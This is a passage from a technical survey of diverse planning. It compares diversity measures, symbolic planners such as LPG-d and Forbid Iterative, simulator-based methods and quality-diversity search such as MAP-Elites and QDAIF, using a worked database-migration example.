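In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, the measures sometimes diverged widely. On one warehouse domain, a planner from Nguyen's group produced 18,038 plans, of which 17,991 were unique. Yet where the researchers could calculate the parsimony ratio, it averaged only 0.53, meaning that about half of a plan's length was needed. Across the study, some plans contained 10 to 30 extra actions. A high diversity score can also come from aimless plans, since in four of five domains a random walk, which chose actions without regard to quality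 or variety, produced more diverse sets than the researchers' version of Coman and Muñoz-Avila's planner.

The study also found a strong trade-off between diversity and quality. It compared the average diversity and average quality of the first ten unique plans from each method. Among problems that at least two methods had solved, more diverse sets had worse plans in 19 of 20 transport problems and in every problem from three other domains. The pattern was not clear in a fifth domain, computer security. Part of the trade-off may come from measuring diversity by counting unshared actions without dividing by the total, because longer plans have more actions to count and are usually lower in quality.

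A quality bound would stop the worst padding. For example, limiting the migration to six actions would exclude A2. But the list with the largest minimum distance would then be A, C and D, which still repeats the outage and omits B. Comparisons between planners also need care, because some planners guarantee quality and others variety. Katz and Sohrabi (2020), in *Reshaping Diverse Planning*, point out that researchers have used the name "diverse planning" for several different computational problems.

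### Distances that use knowledge of the task

Coman and Muñoz-Avila call distances that treat all actions alike quantitative. A qualitative distance uses knowledge of what the actions mean. In a war game, attacking with a battering ram, attacking with a catapult and building fortifications are three different actions, so a quantitative distance makes them equally far apart. A qualitative distance can set the distance between the two attacks to 0, because both use siege engines, and keep building fortifications separate. For the migration, a simple qualitative distance would be 0 if two plans interrupt the service in the same way and 1 if they don't. The overnight copies (plans A, A2 and D) would be at distance 0 from one another, and the only lists of three with a minimum distance of 1 would contain B, C and one overnight copy.

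They generated plans for the strategy game Wargus and ran them. Their qualitative distance was 0 if two plans attacked with the same type of unit and 1 otherwise. For each of five scenarios, each method produced three sets of four plans. The qualitative sets led to 3.2 different game scores on average, compared with 2.3 for the quantitative sets and 1.1 for a planner that sometimes chose at random. Running the plans is a better test than calculating another distance, but this test favoured the qualitative method. The game's penalty for losing a unit depends on the unit's type, so plans that attack with different types will tend to get different scores.

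Bryce tries to get a similar result without asking an expert. A landmark is a condition that every plan must satisfy at some point. Some landmarks can be satisfied in several ways. In one example, every route from the start to the destination must pass through one of four places. For each such landmark, Bryce's distance compares which alternatives the two plans use, then averages the results. Adding a detour or renaming a truck doesn't change which of the four places a plan uses, so it doesn't increase the distance. If the distance is above 0, the plans must reach the goal through different chains of cause and effect. On standard benchmark problems, sets of plans with a high landmark distance typically had a high action distance too, but many sets with a high action distance had a low landmark distance.

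The method depends on which landmarks the software can find. In the migration, the important choice is between stopping the service, mirroring new writes and splitting up the customers. LAMA, the planner that Bryce extended, combines alternatives only if they are versions of one kind of fact, such as being in one place or another, so it would miss this choice. If it found no other choices, every pair of migration plans would have a distance of 0.

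A more direct approach is to measure the results that users care about. Myers and Lee (1999), in *Generating Qualitatively Different Plans through Metatheoretic Biases*, score each plan on criteria such as cost and time, scale the scores from 0 to 1, and treat them as coordinates. The distance between two plans is the straight-line distance between their points. They aim for sets of two to five plans because they expect a user to generally consider only a few at once.

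On this scale, the earlier scores for outage and effort become 0.8 and 0.2 for plan A, and 0.1 and 0.7 for plan B. Suppose plan C scores 0.4 and 0.8, and A2 and D have the same scores as A, so they are at distance 0 from it. A and B are 0.86 apart, A and C 0.72, and B and C 0.32. Any list with two versions of the overnight copy has a minimum distance of 0, so the best list contains one version plus B and C.

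Myers and Lee distinguish two aims for a set of plans. Dispersion is the average distance between the plans, and a high value suits a user who wants to see the extremes. Proximity is the average distance from a point in the space of possible plans to the nearest plan in the set, so if it is low, some plan in the set is probably close to what the user wants. The aims can conflict because a set of extremes may have nothing near the middle.

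### Scoring a list by the reviewers it would serve

Distances reward plans for being far apart, even if nobody would want one of them. The integrated preference function, which Nguyen and colleagues took from research on optimisation, asks instead how well a list would serve a range of possible users. With weights of w on outage and 1 − w on effort, as before, each user picks the plan on the list with the lowest weighted total. If h(w) gives the probability of each weight, the score of a list P is

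∫ h(w) · min over plans p in P of [w · outage(p) + (1 − w) · effort(p)] dw.

This is the average total that users would end up with if each chose the best plan for them. Lower is better. On a ten-point scale, with every weight equally likely, the migration plans give these scores:

| Short list | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 5.00 |
| A, A2, D | 5.00 |
| A2, C, D | 4.20 |
| B | 4.00 |
| A, B | 2.96 |
| A, B, C | 2.96 |

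Adding A2 and D to plan A gains nothing. The list with the largest minimum action distance scores worse than plan B alone and much worse than the two-plan list of A and B.

Adding plan C to A and B doesn't improve the score either, because C is worse than B on both attributes. But the integrated preference function counts only the attributes someone has included, and these two leave out C's advantage, which is that a failure affects only one batch of customers. If the damage from a failure were added as a third attribute, with scores of 8 for A, 8 for B and 2 for C, a reviewer who weighted all three attributes equally would choose C, whose average of 4.67 is lower than B's 5.33 and A's 6.

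It also assumes that users trade attributes at a constant rate. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with seven plans, three of which are each best for some weight on time and cost. One of the other four takes 10 units of time and costs 12. No plan beats it on both attributes, but no constant rate makes it the best choice, so adding it to the three doesn't improve the score. Yet it is the only one of the seven that a user with firm limits of 10 for time and 13 for cost could accept. Reviewers of a migration may well have limits like these, since an outage is acceptable only if it ends by morning.

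Nguyen and colleagues generated plan sets for a range of weights. On 56 of 60 test problems, these sets scored better on this measure than sets generated for action distance. The experiments involved no users, and the method was expected to do well on the measure it aims for. Still, the result shows that sets with varied actions can serve a range of preferences poorly. Roberts and colleagues suggested using the same measure to assess plan sets from the user's point of view.

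### Plans written in prose

A language model's plan isn't built from a fixed list of actions, so any step can be worded in many ways, and a program that compares wording can mistake a rephrased step for a different one. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) examined this problem in mathematical reasoning and found that measures such as word overlap, distances between numerical representations of the text, and the share of unique equations did not reliably detect whether two solutions took different approaches.

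*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) treats two responses as equivalent if a user who has seen one would find the other redundant, which suits a short list well. For problem solving, that means the two use the same strategy. A language model judges which responses are equivalent, and a program can then count the groups. By this rule, plans A and D would probably form one group. The difficult part is still left to the judge, which has to decide what counts as a strategy in a migration.

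*Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) replaces that judgement with a fixed rule for each task. For software repairs, the rule can count two working patches with different text as one result if they modify the same functions. A fixed rule is easier to check than a model's opinion, but it can group together results that should be separate, because two patches to one function may fix a fault in very different ways. Once the plans are grouped, a program can count the groups or calculate how evenly the plans are spread across them, as ModeBench's PCMD does. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) counts combinations of user-defined features.

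### Differences that matter to a reviewer

For a short list, a difference between two plans should count if it could give the reviewer a reason to prefer one of them. In the migration, the reviewer would want to know what happens to customers, what could go wrong and how many people it would affect, what the work costs, how hard it would be to reverse, and what has to be true for the plan to succeed. All these answers are practically the same for plans A, A2 and D, but they differ among A, B and C.

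This position is reasoned but still needs testing. Coman and Muñoz-Avila checked their distance measure against game scores, Bryce compared landmark distance with action distance, and Abdelwahed and colleagues relied on their own intuition about selected examples. To test it directly, researchers could ask reviewers to sort plans into groups and then check which distance measure best reproduces those groups.

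Cost and outage are easy to compare because they are numbers. Risk and reversibility need estimates, such as how many customers a failure at each step would affect and how many hours it would take to return to the old system. If the agent that wrote the plans also supplies the estimates, one mistake can distort both the plans and the short list the reviewer sees.

Causal links can be used to compare plans' assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues treat the initial state as a dummy action that supplies facts to later steps. A program could list the initial facts that each plan relies on and ignore the names of the actions that use them. For example, plan A's list would include a long enough night, which plan B doesn't need. Plans A and D would have the same list, unless plan D also depended on a licence for its tools. But the program could only find assumptions that someone had written into the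 model as preconditions. If a plan were written in prose, a person or another model would have to identify the assumptions first.

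## Symbolic planners that return several plans

The simplest way to get several plans is to run a planner repeatedly with random choices. Myers and Lee objected in 1999 that the differences between such plans would be hard to pick out and might mean nothing to the user. They wanted a planner to produce a few plans of clearly different kinds for people to refine. They expected users to resist giving up full control of planning.

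### Steering a planner with rankings

Myers and Lee used a hierarchical planner, which starts with a broad task such as "move the data" and repeatedly breaks it into more detailed steps. There are usually several ways to break a task down. A separate description of the domain, which they call a metatheory, ranks these options on measures that users care about. In their travel example, a hotel ranks above a motel for comfort and below it for affordability.

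For the migration, suppose the metatheory ranks three ways of moving the data, and the program converts the ranks to numbers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| Method | Continuity of service | Ease |
|---|---|---|
| overnight copy (plan A) | 0 | 1 |
| live copy (plan B) | 1 | 0.5 |
| batches (plan C) | 0.5 | 0 |

To get three plans, the program prepares three planning runs:

1. It divides each measure into three equal intervals: low, middle and high.
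2. It gives each run one interval for continuity and one for ease, pairing them at random and using every interval once.
3. During a run, an option earns 1 point for each measure on which it falls inside the run's interval. If it falls outside, it loses the distance to the interval.
4. The planner tries the option with the highest score first.

A run that combines low continuity with high ease gives the overnight copy 2 points and the other methods −0.83 each, so it produces plan A. High continuity with middle ease produces plan B, and middle continuity with low ease produces plan C. If the program instead pairs low with low, middle with middle and high with high, it never produces plan A, because no run favours a method that is easy but interrupts the service. Of the six possible pairings, three always produce all three plans, and a fourth does so half the time.

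Myers and Lee describe the differences between their plans as guaranteed by design, which seems too strong because the scores only change the order in which the planner tries its options. The advantage is that the planner can still use a low-scoring option if the others don't lead to a plan.

For the evaluation, they generated 100 sets of each size from two to nine plans, using three combinations of measures and, for comparison, random choices. They scored each set by its dispersion and proximity on cost, time and distance travelled. The biased sets did better for sizes two to six, and their scores varied much less from one set to the next. That consistency matters because a user sees only one set. The test somewhat favours the method, though, because the affordability measure used to steer the planner correlates strongly with cost, which is used in the scoring.

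They also suggested using the metatheory to summarise how plans differ, for example by noting that one plan uses public transport wherever possible. A reviewer would probably find this more useful than a distance, which doesn't explain why two plans differ, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out. However, someone has to write a metatheory for every domain, which most later planners avoid by comparing actions or states.

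### Top-k, top-quality and diverse planning

Symbolic planners that return several plans may solve different problems. Top-k planning finds the k highest-quality plans. Top-quality planning finds every plan within a quality bound. Diverse planning finds k plans that differ from one another, with or without a quality bound.

Suppose that plans A and B cost 10 each, as before, and that A2 costs 11, D costs 12 and C costs 13. If these are the only plans, the planners would return:

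| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| top-k: the three cheapest plans | A, B, A2 |
| top-quality: every plan costing at most 20% more than the cheapest | A, B, A2, D |
| diverse: the three plans with the largest minimum action distance | A2, C, D |
| diverse, with the same 20% bound | A2, B, D |

None of these lists contains exactly the three real choices. The bound excludes plan C because of its cost, which doesn't reflect the plan's advantage that a failure affects only one batch of customers. A bound of 30% would allow plan C, but the action distance would then select A2, C and D again.

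A realistic model would also have far more than five plans. Suppose the team can add up to three harmless steps at a cost of 1 each: notifying the staff, updating a status page and writing a log entry. Each step can go anywhere in the plan. Then 336 versions of A, B and D would have a lower cost than plan C, so a top-k planner would have to return at least 337 plans to include C. If it treated reordered plans as the same, only 15 would have a lower cost than C. If notifying the staff cost nothing, a plan could repeat that step any number of times, so infinitely many plans would fall within any bound that plan A meets.

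### Penalising similarity to earlier plans

Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007), in *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, proposed adding a distance measure to an existing planner. Nguyen and colleagues extended this work in 2012 with two planners. One of them, GP-CSP, turns the search for a plan of limited length into a set of constraints, and it produced the comparison of action, state and causal-link distances described earlier. The other, LPG-d, is a version of LPG, which starts with a flawed plan and repairs it through small changes. In outline, LPG-d works like this:

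1. It finds a first plan in the usual way, using an estimate of the remaining work to choose each change.
2. It solves the same problem again, but now the estimate also takes into account how far the new plan is from those already found.
3. It adds the new plan to the set if the plan is far enough from every earlier one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has k plans.

The weight a planner gives to distance between plans can strongly affect which plan it returns next. For example, suppose a simplified planner has already found plan B and now minimises cost plus a penalty for each action shared with an earlier plan.

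| Plan | Cost | Actions shared with B | Total with a penalty of 1 | Total with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| A2 | 11 | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| C | 13 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| D | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With either penalty, the planner returns D next, because D's tools have different names. D shares no actions with the other plans, so the remaining plans' totals stay the same. The planner then returns A if the penalty is 1, which gives the reviewer the overnight copy twice, or C if the penalty is 2, which gives the reviewer all three real choices. The planning problem itself gives no reason to prefer either penalty.

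Katz and Sohrabi also point out that LPG-d can miss a valid set of plans because it never removes a plan it has added. Suppose the user asks for three plans with an action distance of at least 0.8 between each pair. If the planner starts with A, it can add only D, because every other plan is too close to A. It then can't add a third plan, even though A2, C and D meet the requirement.

Changing a planner's estimates also takes detailed knowledge of that planner, and each distance measure needs its own modification. Sometimes the change has too little effect, and the planner finds the same plan again and has to discard it.

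### Forbidding earlier plans

Katz and Sohrabi leave the planner alone and change the problem. Their method, Forbid Iterative, would handle the migration as follows:

1. An ordinary planner solves the problem and returns, say, plan A.
2. The program adds a flag to the problem, initially set to "still following plan A", and counters for the actions in plan A. The flag switches off when a plan uses an action that isn't in A, or uses one of A's actions more often than A does.
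3. The program adds "the flag is off" to the goal. A plan that uses only A's actions, in any order, no longer reaches the goal.
4. The planner solves the new problem and returns another plan.
5. The program goes back to the original problem and forbids every plan that uses only actions from the plans found so far. It repeats this until it has a large pool of plans.
6. It picks k plans from the pool by greedy selection.

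The method works with any planner that accepts the problem format, so it can use faster planners as they are written. The user can also change the distance measure without repeating the search.

Step 3 does not rule out plan A2, because "notify staff" switches the flag off. But step 5 can rule out plans that a reviewer would want. Suppose the program has found A and B. A cautious engineer might suggest copying the data while the service runs, mirroring new writes, and then stopping the service briefly for the final check. All those actions come from A or B, so the program would never find this plan, even though customers would experience it differently from either. The program also fills its pool with symmetric plans, which swap interchangeable objects such as two identical trucks. This produces more plans with little computation, but many of them will be relabelled copies like plan D.

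Katz and Sohrabi tested the method on 1,276 problems from 40 domains, allowing 30 minutes for each. It found five plans for 1,143 problems, compared with 615 for the best of the other planners they tested. For 1,000 plans, the figures were 552 and 7. Part of the advantage could come from their newer underlying planner, but they got similar results with LAMA, the older planner that Bryce had extended.

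The lead in diversity is less clear. Dividing the total diversity scores by the number of solved problems gives an average action distance of 0.64 for five plans, compared with 0.69 for Bryce's landmark planner and 0.35 for Coman and Muñoz-Avila's planner. These averages aren't directly comparable because they cover different problems, and Bryce's planner solved only 178.

A separate test against LPG-d required a minimum action distance between every two plans. The table gives the number of problems solved, with Forbid Iterative first:

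| Plans requested | Distance 0.15 | Distance 0.25 | Distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,011 / 675 | 974 / 671 | 890 / 652 |
| 10 | 946 / 632 | 912 / 623 | 771 / 586 |
| 100 | 569 / 532 | 454 / 517 | 213 / 433 |
| 1,000 | 152 / 396 | 80 / 359 | 3 / 234 |

Forbid Iterative did worse with large sets because it collected at most 2,000 plans, which left little choice when it needed 1,000. Only the first row matters for a short list, and there Forbid Iterative solved more problems at every distance.

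### Choosing among all the good plans

Forbid Iterative doesn't set a minimum quality for its plans. *Bounding Quality in Diverse Planning* (Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea, 2022) first solves the top-quality problem, ignoring reorderings, to find plans within a quality bound, and then selects a varied set from them.

If the user sets a minimum distance, choosing k plans is equivalent to finding a clique in a network. Each plan is a point, two points are connected if their plans are far enough apart, and a clique is a group of points that are all connected to one another. In the migration with a minimum distance of 0.8, the only clique of three is A2, C and D, the set that the planner starting from A could not reach. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

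They also give an exact method for finding the most varied set. Let x_p be 1 if plan p is on the list and 0 if it isn't, and let δ(p, q) be the distance between plans p and q. The program maximises a number z subject to

Σ x_p = k, and z + x_p + x_q ≤ δ(p, q) + 2 for every pair of plans.

If both plans are on the list, the second condition becomes z ≤ δ(p, q). If either is missing, the upper limit on z is at least 1, which has no effect because no distance exceeds 1. The highest possible z is therefore the smallest distance between any two plans on the best list.

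The exact method requires every plan within the bound, and the program stopped without a solution once it had collected 10,000. The better of its two versions solved 379 problems when only optimal plans were allowed, but 196 with a 20% margin, because many more plans qualified. Greedy selection can work with an incomplete collection, and it solved 702 and 624 problems under the same two conditions. When the methods could be compared on lists of five, the greedy list was as varied as the exact one about 60% of the time and usually close otherwise. Greedy selection never took more than 1.2 seconds, while the exact method took up to 29 minutes. Greedy selection is probably good enough for a short list.

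Katz and colleagues also compared their planners with two earlier ones that limit both cost and similarity. For each of 1,192 problems, a planner had to find five plans at least 0.15 apart or prove that no such set existed. When only the lowest-cost plans were allowed, the new planners succeeded on 594 and 631 problems, and the better of the earlier ones on 453. When plans could cost up to 20% more, the new planners succeeded on 564 and 548, and the better earlier one on 548. Collecting every good plan first therefore has a clear advantage only when the cost limit is tight.

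### Grouping near-duplicates

Sets of low-cost plans usually contain many near-duplicates. Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues encountered this problem in *Finding Diverse High-Quality Plans for Hypothesis Generation* (2016), where they used plans as possible explanations of suspicious activity on a computer network. A lower cost meant a more plausible explanation, and an analyst needed to see a few plausible ones.

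The program finds the k lowest-cost plans with an algorithm called K\*. An A\* search explores part of the problem and records where a plan could leave the best path. A second search combines these detours in order of added cost, and the two alternate until there are k plans. The program then groups plans whose similarity exceeds a threshold and presents one from each group. It can measure similarity by actions, states, causal links, costs or final states, but grouping by cost or final state gave the least varied results.

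On the smallest of three reported problem sizes, the representatives had an average cost of 1,502 and an average action distance of 0.51. LPG-d's plans were more varied, with a distance of 0.80, but cost 3,513. On the largest size, the representatives' average cost was similar, at 1,492, but their distance fell to 0.20. LPG-d's plans reached a distance of 0.87 but cost 11 times as much as the representatives. Varied explanations are of little use to an analyst if they are very implausible, but representatives at a distance of 0.20 may not offer much choice either.

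Clustering also can't recover a kind of plan that the search never returned. In the migration with three optional steps, if reorderings counted separately, the 50 top-ranked plans would all be versions of A and B, so no cluster would contain the plan that uses batches.

### Planning with a simulator

All these methods need a written model of every action's preconditions and effects. Some tasks have only a simulator, which calculates what happens after an action but can't list its preconditions and effects. *Diverse, Top-k, and Top-Quality Planning Over Simulators* (Benke, Miller and colleagues, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search for such tasks. The program follows promising branches from the starting point, adds an action, simulates the rest of the task and records the outcome for every step on the branch. After thousands of repetitions, each action in the tree has an estimated value.

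Benke and colleagues compare complete plans by their relative quality, which they calculate by dividing the value of each chosen action by the value of the best action available at that point and multiplying the results. Suppose that after the backup, "stop the service" has a value of 0.9 and "copy everything while the service runs" has a value of 0.8. If plan B copies while the service runs and then takes the best available action at every later step, its relative quality is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The program takes plans from the tree in order of quality and skips any that are too similar to those it has kept.

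The experiment simulated up to five drones carrying medical supplies past hidden enemies on 2,000 random maps. A set of plans succeeded if at least one drone arrived. At medium to high levels of risk, the diverse planner succeeded 1.8 to 3.7 times as often as a planner that returned a single route. It also did better than the top-k planner, which could use the same number of drones, so the variety itself helped. But the drones tried all the routes, whereas a company migrating its database can follow only one plan at a time. Someone would have to pick the right plan in advance, and the experiment didn't test how well people do this.

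The program took about 1.5 seconds to build the tree, then less than 2 milliseconds on average to extract a varied set of plans. A reviewer who found the plans too similar could therefore get a new set almost immediately. However, the new set would come from the same tree, and Monte Carlo search mostly explores plans near the best one, so very different plans may be missing or poorly evaluated.

*Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that uses a simulator and forbids the kinds of plan it has already found. The user defines these kinds by features such as the order in which a plan achieves its goals. The planner writes the features as formulas that state which events must come before others, and it abandons any search branch that matches an earlier kind. *Behaviour Planning* introduced the underlying approach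 and used it with written action models. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (January 2026) applies the approach to tasks such as generating stories.

The 2025 experiments used 1,358 problems and compared the planner, which forbids whole kinds of plan, with a simpler version that forbade only exact plans. Both versions found five plans for 104 problems. On those, the planner's sets contained an average of 4.3 different kinds, compared with 2.4 for the simpler version. The planner took almost five minutes per problem instead of half a minute, and it found five plans for only 108 problems, compared with 201 for the simpler version. Most of the tests also included cost as a feature, which would make A and A2 different kinds of migration just because notifying the staff adds to the cost, so the average of 4.3 may be inflated.

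### When an action can fail

The plans so far depend on every action working. *Multiple Plans are Better than One* (Ghasemi, Crafts and colleagues, 2020) considers tasks where an action's outcome is partly random. The planner must then produce a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in every situation. A migration policy would include what to do if the check fails, such as copying the data again or returning to the old system.

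Ghasemi and colleagues compare policies by the share of time each one spends in every combination of situation and action. The distance between two policies is 0 if these shares are identical and 1 if they have no combination in common. Their program looks for k policies that maximise

average reward + λ · average distance between pairs,

where λ sets the importance of variety. In their motivating case, the reward covers only the known goals, and a person chooses from the set according to preferences that the program does not know.

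They tested this on simulated robots in a building with nine rooms, where each attempted move had a 95% chance of working. There were six sensible combinations of doors between the start and the goal, so they asked for six policies. With λ at 2, several policies in their example were almost identical. With λ at 8, the policies used more of the building, though in two pairs both policies still went through the same doors. Around that value the average reward began to fall sharply, because in some trials the best-scoring policies were very different from one another but no longer reached the goal. A quality bound would have excluded these policies, but a weighted sum can still score them highly if they are varied enough.

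Asking for more policies also reduced the average distance between them. In one trial with λ at 8, the planner returned four distinct routes when asked for four, but five distinct routes and a near-copy when asked for six. A planner that serves human reviewers should probably return fewer plans than requested when it runs out of distinct ones.

### Errors in the action model

A symbolic planner can guarantee only that a plan works in its model of the domain. *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models* (Nguyen, 2014) describes specifying a domain completely as time-consuming and error-prone. If nobody has recorded that mirroring writes needs spare capacity on the old system, the planner will treat plan B as valid even when that system is overloaded. If the model lacks the action "route that batch to the new system", the planner can't propose plan C, whatever distance or penalty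 it uses.

Generating more plans does not correct such errors and can even hide them, because varied plans can look like independent solutions even when they all depend on the same false assumption. With a simulator, nobody has to write down each action's effects, but the simulator can contain the same mistake.

These planners' evaluations also don't show that reviewers would notice. They measured the number of problems solved, the cost and variety of the plans, or, in the drone experiment, whether a simulated delivery succeeded. The researchers often justified their work by the needs of a person choosing a plan, but none of these experiments had a person choose one.

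## Quality-diversity search: the best plan of each kind

In the last section, Plan C, which moves the customers in batches, often missed the short list because it costs more than the other plans. But a reviewer might pay more for a migration in which a failure affects only one batch. Quality-diversity search avoids this problem by comparing each plan only with others of the same kind. It comes from evolutionary computation, where a program repeatedly makes altered copies of its stored solutions and keeps the better ones.

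An ordinary search looks for the solution with the highest quality Q. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes a search that divides the possible behaviours into regions N₁ to Nₜ and looks for the solution with the highest Q in each. A solution's behaviour is what it does, such as how long an outage it causes, not how it is written. All regions count equally, including those where even the best solution is mediocre.

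Quality-diversity search differs from searching for the best trade-offs between several objectives. With the earlier scores, plan C causes a longer outage than plan B (4 against 1) and takes more effort (8 against 7), so a program that keeps only the best trade-offs would drop it. A program that keeps the easiest plan for short, medium and long outages would keep A, B and C. Keeping plan C isn't always an advantage, because nobody would choose it over plan B unless it had some other merit.

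### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, went further and removed the goal from the search. They focused on deceptive problems, where steps that seem to approach the goal lead to a dead end. Their example is a woven finger trap, which tightens when people pull their fingers apart and loosens when they push them together.

Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. A program that rewards controllers for ending near the exit often settles on ones that drive into a dead end close to it, as *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains. Novelty search instead rewards a controller for ending up somewhere that earlier ones did not. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, it reached the exit after significantly fewer trials than rewarding closeness did. In the hardest maze of *Surprise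 Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), rewarding closeness failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48.

However, novelty alone is a poor guide to migration plans. A plan that stopped the service for a year would score highly simply because no earlier plan had done so.

### MAP-Elites

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents MAP-Elites, an algorithm that combines variety with quality. The user chooses a quality measure and a few behaviour descriptors, which are features used to sort solutions into kinds. The user then divides each descriptor into intervals to form a grid, and the program stores at most one solution per cell.

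For the migration, let quality be low cost. One descriptor is downtime, the longest interruption that any customer experiences, divided into minutes and hours. The other is reversibility: if the team finds a fault just after the first switch, must it move every customer back to the old system, or only one group? The search then works like this:

1. The program generates some plans at random and puts each in its cell.
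2. It picks a stored plan at random and changes it, or combines parts of two stored plans.
3. It evaluates the new plan's cost, downtime and reversibility.
4. If the plan's cell is empty, or the plan is cheaper than the one already there, the program stores it. Otherwise it discards it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it runs out of time or has filled enough cells.

With the costs from the last section, part of a run might look like this:

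| New plan | Cost | Cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 11 | hours, every customer | stored |
| D | 12 | hours, every customer | discarded, because A2 is cheaper |
| A (A2 without "notify staff") | 10 | hours, every customer | replaces A2 |
| B | 10 | minutes, every customer | stored |
| C | 13 | minutes, one group | stored |

The program keeps plans A, B and C, the three real choices. Using different action names doesn't help plan D, and plan C stays despite its cost because no other plan is in its cell.

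The cell for hours of downtime and one group is still empty. By combining A and C, the program might find a plan E that copies half of the customers' data on one night and the other half on the next, stopping the service only for the half it is moving. Plan E wouldn't need to mirror new writes, and a failure on the first night would spare half of the customers. But a cell can stay empty either because no plan fits it or because the search failed to find one that does, as Mouret and Clune point out. A reviewer therefore can't conclude from an empty cell that such a plan is impossible.

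They describe a related problem in the design of simulated soft robots, where earlier searches rarely used a stiff, bone-like material. Rewarding its use might have produced robots with too much of it, and nobody knew the right amount. When the amount of bone is a descriptor, the program looks for the best robot at each level. In the same way, making reversibility a descriptor means the developer doesn't have to decide how much weight to give it before the reviewer has seen how much worse the more reversible plans are in other respects.

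Mouret and Clune also tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks for pattern recognition, with wiring cost and modularity as the descriptors. Over 20 runs, it beat random sampling, a search for performance alone and an extension of novelty search on all four of their measures. It even found a better single network than the search for performance alone. They think this is because the problem is deceptive, and a solution stored in one cell can be a step toward a better one in another. They called these results preliminary, but the idea makes sense for plans too. For example, an awkward plan that both stops the service and mirrors new writes becomes a live copy if the step that stops the service is deleted.

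### Coverage and the quality-diversity score

Researchers commonly judge such a search by two numbers. Coverage is the number of cells the program filled divided by the number it could have filled. The quality-diversity score, which Pugh and colleagues introduced, adds up the quality of the best solution in every filled cell. Suppose that a plan's quality is 20 minus its cost, that plan E costs 12, and that all four cells can be filled:

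| Plans found | Coverage | Quality-diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 10 |
| A, A2, D | 1/4 | 10 |
| A, B | 1/2 | 20 |
| A, B, C | 3/4 | 27 |
| A, B, C, E | 1 | 35 |

Padding and relabelling don't raise this score, although they could raise the distances between action sets. The score does combine the number of plans with their quality, which a reviewer would want to keep separate. For example, two good plans worth 10 each score the same as four poor ones worth 5 each.

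It also depends on where the cells begin and end. If the boundary between short and long outages is one hour, plans with outages of 59 and 61 minutes count as different kinds, while plans with outages of 61 minutes and nine hours count as the same kind. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) propose measures that don't divide the descriptors into cells. Boundaries can still be useful for a short list if they match a real limit, such as the start of the working day.

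### Behaviour Planning

MAP-Elites has to change solutions and see where they land because it can't search the grid directly. Mouret and Clune note that it would be unnecessary if a program could. Abdelwahed and colleagues found a way to do this in symbolic planning, where a program can state which cells the next plan must avoid. Their Behaviour Planning method would handle the migration as follows:

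1. The program writes a logical formula that is true only if a valid plan with a given number of steps exists. It adds formulas that calculate the plan's downtime and reversibility.
2. A general-purpose solver looks for values that make everything true. From these the program reads off a plan and its cell.
3. The program adds a condition that forbids this cell and runs the solver again.
4. It stops when no new cell is reachable. If the user wanted more plans than that, it adds further plans from the cells it has already found.

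If the solver returns plan D first, step 3 also rules out A and A2, so the next plan must be of another kind. Forbid Iterative, the planner from the last section that forbids earlier plans' actions, could still return A after D. But Behaviour Planning keeps the first plan it finds in each cell, while MAP-Elites keeps the best. The reviewer would therefore see D, with a cost of 12, instead of A, with a cost of 10, unless the quality bound was tight enough to exclude D.

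Abdelwahed and colleagues compared their planner, Behaviour Planning, with Forbid Iterative on 1,450 problems from 41 domains, allowing 30 minutes per problem. The descriptors were the plan's length, the number of resources it used, such as trucks or rovers, and the order in which it achieved its goals. In one test, the planners had to return five plans of the shortest possible length. On the 183 problems that both solved, Behaviour Planning's sets contained an average of 4.4 kinds of plan, compared with 3.4 for the first five plans from Forbid Iterative. Choosing five plans from Forbid Iterative's larger pool to include as many kinds as possible raised its average only to 3.6.

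However, Behaviour Planning solved only 213 problems in that test, while Forbid Iterative solved 587. When plans could be up to twice the shortest length, the figures were 65 and 631. The researchers blame their simple encoding of the formulas, and a better one might fix the problem. The variety result is also less surprising because the test counted exactly the kinds that Behaviour Planning was set to vary.

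A reviewer can also see from the cells how two plans differ, which a distance can't show. *From Stories to Cities to Games* gives an example using land-use plans for the Scottish town of St Andrews, sorted by a sustainability score and a score for the mix of land uses. Two plans scored high on sustainability, one with a fairly high mix and the other with a below-average mix. The other examples were stories that end in different marriages, and two ways through part of a Super Mario level, where Mario kills an enemy in one and avoids it in the other. The researchers chose the descriptors themselves, and no town planner or author judged the results. They say the method's drawback is the work of designing descriptors, and they would like software to do some of it.

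### Language models as writers and judges

Random edits would turn a plan written in prose into nonsense, but a language model can edit the plan so that it still reads as one. It can also estimate the plan's quality and descriptors. Bradley and colleagues (2023) used language models for both tasks in QDAIF, the version of MAP-Elites they presented in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*.

In the QDAIF poetry experiment, the grid had five genres, such as "haiku", and five tones, such as "dark". The program picked a stored poem and asked GPT-4 to write a new one inspired by it, in a different genre and tone. GPT-4 then named the closest genre and tone and rated the poem from 1 to 10. After 200 rounds, QDAIF had a quality-diversity score of 130 out of 250. Writing 200 unrelated poems scored 76, and rewriting the same starting poem each time scored 99.

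QDAIF still left some cells empty, including some for limericks, so the researchers tried naming a random genre and tone in each rewrite request. This version scored about the same as asking GPT-4 for a new poem in a random genre and tone. So if a developer wants a short list of plans and can already name the few cells a reviewer cares about, asking for one plan per cell may work as well as evolving the plans.

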